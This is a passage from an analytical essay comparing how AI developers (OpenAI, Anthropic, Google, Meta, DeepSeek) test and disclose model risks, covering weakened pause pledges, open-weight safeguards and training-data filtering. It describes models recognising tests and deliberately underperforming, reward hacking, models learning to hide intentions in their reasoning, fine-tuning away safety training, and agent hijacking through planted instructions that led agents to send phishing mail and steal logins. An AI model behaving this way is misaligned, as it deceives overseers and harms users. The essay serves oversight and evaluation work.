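The companies test for overlapping sets of dangers. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement (roughly, the ability to speed up AI research). Anthropic tests for chemical and biological weapons and for the ability to do AI research autonomously, and separately estimates the risk that a model acts in ways the company did not intend. Google covers all of these areas and adds radiological and nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation.

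The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of evaluations and its varied outside testers. The lead is small, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all got a C+. The reviewers graded Google before it published the Argon report, which may now be the broadest of the three companies' reports.

For example, a model meets Anthropic's lower biological threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which require rarer expertise. Neither definition includes a number, so Anthropic has to judge what "significantly" means. The reviewers want Anthropic to use quantitative thresholds tied to levels of risk instead. That would make the decision easier to check, but a precise score on a poorly chosen test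 could give false confidence.

Anthropic assesses its less powerful models partly by comparing them with more powerful ones. Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2, and Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 5.5 did not reach CB-2 either. This is reasonable if the more capable model is better at everything relevant, but it isn't always. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic responds that Haiku struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences and did poorly on long, open-ended research tasks. This explanation is plausible, and readers can assess it only because Anthropic published the Haiku result.

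OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, but the model might have seen some of the material during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor and found two previously unreported flaws. The published results are for the level of access given to approved cyber users, and the default version is more restricted.

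A longer report can still be hard to interpret. Thezvi could not work out what many of the scores in Google's report meant. He also thought Google had sometimes picked an earlier Gemini model for comparison because Argon would beat it. These are one reader's complaints, but using a different baseline for each test would make it hard to tell whether the model has improved overall.

A more general difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better and look safer than it is, or deliberately underperform and look less capable. OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Google's chapter on weapons has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. thezvi reports that awareness is much higher in Argon, but found mixed evidence on how much it affected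 the results.

### Outside testing and independent review

Google's report has a general section on independent external testing and further ones for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Google also says it takes part in the US government's voluntary process for giving officials access to models before release. Anthropic reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI institutes to test resistance to hidden malicious instructions. Using an outsider's benchmark makes it harder for a company to choose easy questions, but it is a weaker check than letting the outsider run the tests and publish the results.

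Outside testers try the model and report what happened, whereas independent reviewers of a company's own evaluations would check whether the tests were hard enough, whether the company tried seriously to bring out the model's full abilities, and whether its conclusions follow from the results. The Future of Life Institute treats outside testing and independent review as separate indicators. Its reviewers credit Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits and tell Google to establish an independent audit, so even the leading companies still have work to do on independent review.

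Another indicator covers human uplift trials, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and a similar group attempts it with ordinary tools such as a search engine. If 30% of the first group succeed and 20% of the second, the model's uplift is 10 percentage points. These trials measure practical help more directly than an automated quiz does, because a model can answer many questions about a subject correctly without helping a novice much, or can help with the one step where novices usually fail. However, the trials are slow and expensive, and researchers have to use safer substitute tasks because it would be unethical to let participants finish making a weapon.

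Anthropic indicates that it tests its frontier models with human experts and participants. It ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, because Haiku is not at the frontier. Tests with participants measure uplift only if they include an unaided comparison group.

### Release decisions

Each company released its model with extra safeguards or restricted access. Anthropic treats Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and uses the same chemical and biological filters for it as for the earlier Opus 5. Opus 5.5 is also between these thresholds but has broader safeguards, so the thresholds set a minimum and Anthropic decides what to add.

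OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity and as High for biological and chemical threats. It is also the first model OpenAI has released externally with a High rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards so far. Thezvi praises the company for admitting that the model had reached this level, but doubts that the added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most.

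Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several of the company's thresholds, according to thezvi. It released the model in phases, first to vetted cyber defenders and then to paying customers. Google found no significant speed-up in AI research overall from Argon, but it did find that some components of the research are becoming automated.

Outsiders know less about who at these companies can block a release. The Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Google's framework requires an internal governance body to approve a documented safety case before a broad release, according to a summary by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas. The reviewers could not tell which body, if any, can stop a release independently of Google's executives. They consider Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the three and gave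 it the highest grade, though only a B-.

Some risks can also arise before a company decides whether to release a model publicly, since employees may already have used it for weeks. In a section on internal use, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 describes controls similar to those for outside users. The reviewers had earlier told OpenAI to assess such risks before broad internal use, and controls do not replace that assessment. The reviewers credit Google with extending its framework to internal deployment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, commits the company to checking for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life.

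In August 2026, Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk from unintended model behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain. Few companies publish estimates that would let outsiders see such a change.

### Weaker promises to pause

A safety framework has the most effect when it can require a company to stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some of the new conditions for pausing depend on what competitors do.

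Anthropic changed its framework in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

If adequate safeguards would take six months to build, a developer nine months ahead could pause to build them and still lead, so its pledge would still apply. A developer only three months ahead would lose its lead by pausing, so the condition would allow it to continue. The pledge therefore lapses in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to cut corners.

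Anthropic's stated reason is that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI gave itself a related option to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to say so publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. According to ConductAtlas, Google acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. That acknowledgement does not go as far as a clause letting Google relax those measures.

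The Institute's reviewers were unpersuaded. They said the changes, which they called a "moving goalpost," had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and they want Anthropic and Google to reverse them. A pledge is most valuable when it is hard to keep, so a company that can rewrite its pledge at that point has promised very little. Competitors also have less reason to expect others to match their restraint. The reviewers are not neutral, however. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several members of its panel share those concerns.

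The disagreement is largely about what a developer would achieve by pausing alone, and there is little evidence on this. If competitors would catch up within weeks and release something less safe, Anthropic's argument is strong. If the leader's research also helps competitors advance, or if a public pause would push governments to act, stopping alone could do more good than Anthropic assumes in its new policy.

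Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Institute, these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. Such conditional pledges could in principle work better than unilateral ones, because companies that can verify that their rivals have stopped don't have to fear falling behind. But the companies would need to agree on when to start a pause. None promised to go first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger one, what would end it or who would decide.

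On 31 August 2026, Anthropic called for the industry to coordinate on safety and on the pace of development. Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company must be willing to slow down or hold off on further scaling when it is not confident enough in safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI had paused some model development for two weeks that summer, after models it was testing were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So a company can still pause without waiting for its competitors. But a company gives up far less in a two-week pause after a public incident than in an open-ended one before any harm has occurred, which is what the original pledges were for.

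## Llama and gpt-oss, open weights from large Western developers

Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, so developers must decide before release which protections to build in, and users can then change those protections. Meta and OpenAI have far larger budgets than most open-weight developers, so their open-weight models give a good idea of how much protection is possible with ample money and expertise.

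### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it published a detailed account of the model's safety training. According to the Llama 2 paper, Meta fine-tuned the model on safe answers to hostile prompts, then used reinforcement learning with two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The two aims can conflict, since a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. More than 350 people tested the model by trying to provoke harmful answers. Meta did little to filter harmful content out of the pretraining data, partly so that developers could use the model for tasks such as detecting hate speech.

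With Llama 3 in 2024, Meta reported how often the model broke its safety rules and how often it refused harmless requests. It also ran small trials to test whether the model helped people plan cyberattacks or chemical and biological attacks, and found no significant advantage over using the internet alone. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a model card but no comparable paper. By then it was filtering its pretraining data, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta among several developers that mention filtering without precisely describing what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that it worked.

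Meta introduced Llama Guard in December 2023 to provide some of the protection that a hosted service would have. An operator gives it a conversation and a list of forbidden categories, and it labels a message safe or unsafe and names any category it violates. The operator can rewrite the categories to suit the application. This is useful to a company that wants to keep its chatbot from producing harmful content, but someone who downloads Llama to cause harm can leave Llama Guard out.

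The Llama documents also had a weakness in how they measured risk. In the OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) count Llama 3 among the releases whose developers estimated harm from how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. They object that this tests only the model as released, while a determined attacker would modify it first. This is a little unfair to Meta, which had also run the trials on attack planning, but they are right to object to relying on refusals.

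### Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer

Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the Muse family would include new open-source models, Ars Technica reported. In a safety report published almost three weeks after the launch, Meta judged that Muse Spark would probably count as "high risk" for chemical and biological harm if released without safeguards. It had therefore added refusals on dangerous topics, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring for potential attackers. With these safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

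On one set of hazardous biology requests, the deployed Muse Spark refused 98.0% of the time, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta credits its strong refusals to pretraining data filtering, safety training and guardrails around the model. A downloaded copy would lack the guardrails and monitoring, and would probably refuse fewer such requests.

The safeguards were also less effective against persistent attackers. In tests with an automated attacker that adapted over several messages, Muse Spark produced prohibited content 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Opus 4.6. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. In a follow-up, Meta found evidence that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none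 of them about dangerous capabilities.

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight model in 16 months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta distilled the 30-billion-parameter model from the larger Muse Spark, training Glimmer partly to reproduce Spark's behaviour. Glimmer can run on a single consumer graphics card. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, gave it 35 points on its index of general ability, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's flagship at the time.

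In its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta strongly recommends running Glimmer with additional guardrails. Meta ran some of its safety tests on Glimmer combined with filters on prompts and answers, so those results describe a system that users have to assemble themselves. Meta says Glimmer falls outside its framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. As a precaution, Meta still rated the model, at "moderate or lower" risk in all three of the framework's severe-risk areas.

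Meta based only the chemical and biological rating on tests of Glimmer itself. It inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from Muse Spark, which had received the same ratings and is broadly stronger. This inference is mostly reasonable for cyberattacks, because Meta had based Muse Spark's rating mainly on its limited hacking ability. But Meta had also cited Muse Spark's refusals and its own monitoring for misuse, and it can't monitor people who run Glimmer on their own computers.

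The table below combines scores on three biology tests from Meta's documents on the two models. Gemma 4 31B is an open-weight model from Google, and Kimi K3 is a much larger one from Moonshot. A higher score means the model has more knowledge that could help with legitimate research or with harm.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 54.4% | 41.5% | 50.6% | 58.9% |
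| Human pathogens | 55.7% | 52.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 49.7% | 37.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% |

Glimmer did worse than Gemma 4 on all three tests, so its release probably added little to what people could already download. Kimi K3's results are more worrying, because it is downloadable and beat Muse Spark on two tests and nearly matched it on the third, and Meta thought Muse Spark would probably be high risk without safeguards. The scores come from separate documents and the test conditions may have differed, so small gaps mean little.

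Meta also tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the harder steps that might stop someone from carrying out an attack. The best open model scored higher than Muse Spark on the biological part (56.3% against 50.0%) but lower on the chemical part (53.3% against 66.7%). These scores support the impression that by spring 2026 some open-weight models were close to the level at which Meta wanted safeguards on its own service.

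On the day it released Glimmer, Meta also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). That would be much harder to justify than releasing Glimmer, because Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found in July that the previous version might reach the high-risk threshold without safeguards, for cyberattacks as well as for chemical and biological harm. If the same is true of version 1.2, its safety after release would depend on the protections that remain in the weights.

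### Meta's opposite results on two indices

Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the FLI Index between December 2025 and July 2026. But its Transparency Index score, which rose from 54 in 2023, the highest that year, to 60 in 2024, fell to 31 in 2025. Among the six companies that Wan and colleagues assessed in all three editions, Meta went from first to last.

These results are compatible because they concern different models and mostly different questions. The 2025 Transparency Index scored Llama 4, while the July 2026 edition of the FLI Index used evidence from after Muse Spark's launch. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a safety framework that describes risks and threats in more detail, and with rewarding people who report flaws related to catastrophic risk. Safety also has little weight in the Transparency Index. Llama 4 earned Meta one of the ten points for risks and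 mitigations, and all ten would have raised its total only to 40, still slightly below average.

Meta's rise in the FLI Index is also less impressive than its change in rank suggests. It would have come fourth in July even with its December score, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that score. Meta's best grade was a C- for its safety framework, and it got an F for existential safety. The reviewers found its whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought Meta undermined it, partly by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

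Part of the improvement came from documents that Meta wrote for Muse Spark, a closed model. The Muse Spark report is much more informative about severe risks than the Llama 4 card, but outsiders can't download the model to check the results, as they could with Llama 4.

### What OpenAI built into gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The company published a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other companies would build the systems around the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used filters first built for GPT-4o to remove harmful material from the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

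OpenAI trained gpt-oss for safety with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. It also taught the model to give some instructions priority over others, so that a user can't easily override the rules set by whoever runs the service.

As released, the gpt-oss models refused about as reliably as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar ability. On a test of known jailbreaks, the larger gpt-oss model avoided unsafe answers 97.9% to 99.3% of the time, depending on the category, compared with 97.4% to 99.1% for o4-mini. On a harder set of realistic conversations, gpt-oss scored from 69% to 97%, generally higher than o4-mini, though not on requests about violent crime.

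gpt-oss was weaker than o4-mini at following the order of precedence among instructions. When users tried to extract confidential instructions from the operator, the larger gpt-oss model resisted 83.2% of the time, compared with 99.3% for o4-mini. This weakness is especially serious in an open-weight model because a small company running gpt-oss may depend on such instructions as its main control. OpenAI notes that companies can fine-tune the model to make it more robust, but customers of a hosted service would not have to do that work.

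OpenAI also chose not to train the model's chain of thought to look acceptable, so that outside operators could monitor it for signs of misbehavior. Earlier research had found that a model trained this way can learn to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. OpenAI advises operators not to show the chain of thought to users unfiltered, since it may contain invented claims or offensive language.

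### Testing a deliberately misused version

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out what a skilled attacker could do with the weights, using a method Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI then took the attacker's role and fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model with its own training methods.

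The researchers first undid the effect of the model's safety training, so that it refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to web browsing, and another on cybersecurity puzzles in which the model must break into a test system to find hidden text. They compared these versions mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

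Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. But the fine-tuned version still did worse than o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it led by one point. It was good at written questions and much worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures. One test used 52 procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that were not online. No model reached the threshold of 36.4%, a score that about one in five of the participating experts with doctorates would beat.

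The extra cybersecurity training made little difference. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and neither model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches too soon. The reassuring result is therefore less likely to last, because developers are working hard to fix those weaknesses for commercial reasons.

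OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. The company also asked whether gpt-oss would make open-weight models as a group significantly more dangerous. It found that an existing open model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba scored close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI had not given those models the same malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much danger gpt-oss added.

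I this kind of comparison has a flaw, it is that a long series of small steps can cover a large distance.

If each new open model scores only two points above the best existing one, no single release looks significant, but after ten releases the best open model has gained 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers should consider absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

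The test also falls slightly short of the worst case described in the paper's title. OpenAI used relatively small datasets and simple tools, and it did not try adding the filtered documents back. A better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model. Still, testing a modified model is far more relevant to an open release than reporting refusal rates.

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft and some unpublished details, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

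OpenAI made some substantial changes, including adding training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, building the new test with unpublished procedures and updating an old virology test. It rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to use more elaborate tools and repeated attempts throughout the evaluations, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to drop a test of published laboratory procedures that covers real risks imperfectly. The third concerned attackers who combine open and closed models. Readers know about these disagreements only from OpenAI's summary, which explains the company's reasons at more length than the reviewers'.

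SecureBio also ran four automated tests of its own, on which the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average. In SecureBio's broader assessment, which included attempts by people to misuse the model, it was below o3 in reliability and depth.

### Which safeguards survive a download

| Technique | After people download the weights |
|---|---|
| Service-level safeguard | Absent unless the new operator builds one |
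| Guard model | Available separately, and optional |
| Safety training | Present, but users can train it away |
| Pretraining data filtering | Present, and harder to reverse |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Informative only about the kinds of modification that testers tried |
| Frontier safety framework | Can prevent or delay a release, but can't reverse it |

Safety training is easy to remove because it seems to change what a model does with its knowledge more than the knowledge itself. A model that refuses to explain something can usually still explain it, and a little further training is enough to make it do so. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing methods for protecting safety training from tampering consistently fail within several hundred training steps, and often much sooner. A step is one round of adjustments to the model's parameters, and anyone equipped to run a hundred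 can cheaply run thousands.

Users can also weaken safety training by accident. Several earlier studies found that fine-tuning on harmless material can undo safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may therefore make it less safe, and would have to repeat the safety tests to find out.

Safety training is still useful. Most people who download a model don't want to remove its refusals, and the training protects their customers from many harmful answers. It protects much less against deliberate misuse, even by people with no technical skill. Wallace and colleagues point out that other people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, which an attacker can simply download. Protection against misuse therefore depends on how hard it is for the first person to remove the safeguard, because everyone else can copy the result.

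### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Filtering training data should be harder to undo than safety training. O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training several models from scratch, some of them on filtered data. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

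The filter had two stages. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, and more than 90% of the documents passed without further checks. A small classifier then identified which of the flagged documents were a concern. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

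The researchers tested the models with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Knowledge was hard to measure this way, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. They therefore removed items that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made another version in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance when judging answers separately, and they showed no apparent loss on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

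The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened the main alternative they tested.

Ten thousand steps is still not very many. The attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and an attacker could pay for more. The researchers think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the fairly harmless biology dataset and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. But they did not measure how much of it an attacker would need, so the practical cost of reversing a filter remains uncertain.

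OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, and found that gpt-oss's biology knowledge was about what its general ability would predict. This doesn't contradict the *Deep Ignorance* results, because halving a dataset leaves many documents that contain the same facts, while the stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly every document that mentioned the subject. The comparison also tested only the reduction in biology data, so it provides little evidence about OpenAI's separate filter for hazardous content.

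The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it finds elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. But if a model can find such information with a search tool, an attacker could have looked it up without the model, which limits how much extra help the model provides.

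Circuit breaking, a form of training after pretraining that disrupts how a model internally processes harmful subjects, helped with this problem. It made the models less able to use dangerous information even when the answer was in the prompt. Circuit breaking alone wore off quickly under fine-tuning, so it and filtering cover some of each other's weaknesses. No combination the researchers tried withstood every attack. They also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, which gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the test.

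These results may not apply to the models people use. The test models were small even by 2025 standards, handled only text and had no training as chatbots. Answering multiple-choice questions about biology facts is also very different from giving practical help in a laboratory. Larger models might work out missing facts from related ones that the filter let through, and the experiment can't show how often that would happen.

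Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because rudeness or willingness to help a criminal doesn't depend on precise facts the way knowledge of a rare pathogen does. If they are right, filtering could make an open-weight model less useful for building a biological weapon but would do little to prevent harassment or fraud.

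More developers, including Meta and Tencent, now report filtering their training data. These reports are hard to interpret without numbers, because a developer could truthfully say it filters its data after removing far less than the 8% or 9% removed for the most strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* models. Outsiders would need to know how much data the developer removed and how much the model knows after someone has tried to teach it the removed material.

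## What DeepSeek discloses and what testers found

In 2025 DeepSeek published safety results for R1, the reasoning model that made it famous that January, with and without the filter on its hosted service. The difference directly measures the protection people lose when they download the weights. DeepSeek's report on V4, a much more capable model from April 2026, has no section on safety.

### Safety training for R1

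The first R1 report, released with the weights, mentioned a final training stage meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful, but gave no safety test results. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025. The expanded text, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by Guo, Yang and colleagues, explains the training in more detail and adds a long safety report.

DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. It used them to train a reward model that scores new answers for safety. During reinforcement learning, R1 wrote a group of answers to each prompt, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A second reward model scored helpfulness. Each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and its answers were scored only for that quality. This separation probably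 teaches the model little about partly legitimate requests, where a good answer has to be both safe and useful.

R1's safety training used these scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek had found that longer training against reward models could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without behaving better.

The safety score covered R1's reasoning as well as its final answer. OpenAI avoided this kind of training with gpt-oss because a model trained this way might learn to hide its intentions. DeepSeek had a practical reason to use it, since harmful material can reach the user as easily through the reasoning as through the answer.

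DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, an experimental version that it rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting. R1-Zero had no safety reward, so DeepSeek's use of safety training varied even between models in the same release.

### What the filter adds

DeepSeek calls the filter on its hosted service a risk control system. After each exchange, the service checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with instructions to judge the answer against 11 safety standards. The service can then withdraw the exchange. The keyword check keeps costs down because V3 processes only the exchanges that match.

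The standards cover weapons and cybercrime, but also rude language, stock-market predictions and compliance with local policies. An answer can therefore break them without being dangerous.

To measure the effect, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It used a version of GPT-4o to grade the answers, and the grades matched those of human judges on more than 95% of a sample. The table shows the results, which for other companies' models include the effect of any filters on their services.

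| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the filter | 5.3% | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% |

The filter cut R1's unsafe answers by about two thirds, or 16.7 percentage points, but refusals rose by 21.7 points. On balance, about 5% of the questions went from a safe answer to a refusal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly as few unsafe answers as the filtered R1 and refused far less often.

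Without the filter, R1 had the highest rate of unsafe answers in the table. It did worse than V3, although DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model. Guo and colleagues write that R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behaviour exceptionally well, but this is true only of DeepSeek's service, which applies the filter. With the filter, 6.6% of R1's answers in that category were unsafe, a lower rate than for any of the other companies' models. Without it, as in the model that people download, the figure was 28.9%, the highest of all the models tested.

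R1 looked safer on public benchmarks. It scored between 94.8% and 97.5% on five of the six that DeepSeek reports, close to the American models. On the sixth, HarmBench, it scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributes this mainly to copyright, since R1 will write out the lyrics of a famous song when asked. That is much less worrying than help with a weapon. R1's reasoning also lowered the score. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and tested only the final answers, the unfiltered score rose to 58.0%.

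DeepSeek reports an average score of 95.0% across the six benchmarks with the filter and 85.9% without it. But the second average replaces only the HarmBench score, so it may understate the filter's effect. The five easier benchmarks also measure the unfiltered model's safety poorly, since a quarter of its answers to DeepSeek's own questions were unsafe.

DeepSeek then tested the models in 50 languages. R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.3%. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. A model that refused every question would therefore score 80%, more than R1 scored without the filter.

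Guo and colleagues rate R1's safety as moderate without the filter, about the same as GPT-4o's, and superior with it. They admit that attackers can jailbreak R1, that its better reasoning can make a harmful plan more workable, and that anyone who downloads it can fine-tune away its protections. They recommend that other companies running R1 build a similar filter, and they print the full instructions for the reviewing model. Because V3's weights are public too, an operator could rebuild most of the system, but it would need its own keyword list and enough hardware to run a second large model.

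This disclosure is fairly extensive, but it has two big limits. The safety report covers the filter, public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own questions, other languages and jailbreaks, none of which is a dangerous-capability evaluation. DeepSeek also published the report eight months after the weights, and some of its comparisons use benchmark results from April 2025, three months after R1's release. The first companies to download the model therefore had to decide whether to trust it without any of this evidence.

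### What the V4 report covers

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is more than 50 pages long. Its table of contents lists sections on the model's design, training, computing infrastructure and performance, including separate tests of Chinese writing, search, office work and programming. It lists no section on safety or on a filter for the hosted service.

The description of the training data mentions only one kind of filtering, which removes mass-produced and templated web pages because training on too many of them can make a model worse. Filters that remove dangerous knowledge have a different purpose.

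DeepSeek also changed how it trains models after pretraining. It first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, then trained a single model to imitate them. For tasks without a clearly correct answer, it replaced the reward model that produces a single score with the model itself, which judges answers against written criteria. R1's safety training depended on the older kind of reward model, so the R1 paper is no longer a reliable guide to how DeepSeek teaches its models to refuse.

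DeepSeek may well have safety results for V4 that it has not published. It built its set of 1,120 questions to monitor the safety of its models, and running them on a new model would take little effort. The R1 paper may have so much more on safety than the V4 report because it was peer reviewed, and a journal's referees can ask for tests that a company doesn't need to include in its own technical report. If so, the V4 report may be closer to DeepSeek's normal practice than the R1 safety report is.

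### CAISI's tests of September 2025

In the same month as the *Nature* paper, the US government published its own evaluation of DeepSeek. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran the tests. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 from May 2025 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 public and private benchmarks, most of which measured ability rather than safety.

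The testers gave the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

The other main security test concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in emails, websites or files that an agent reads while it works. On average, agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole users' login details.

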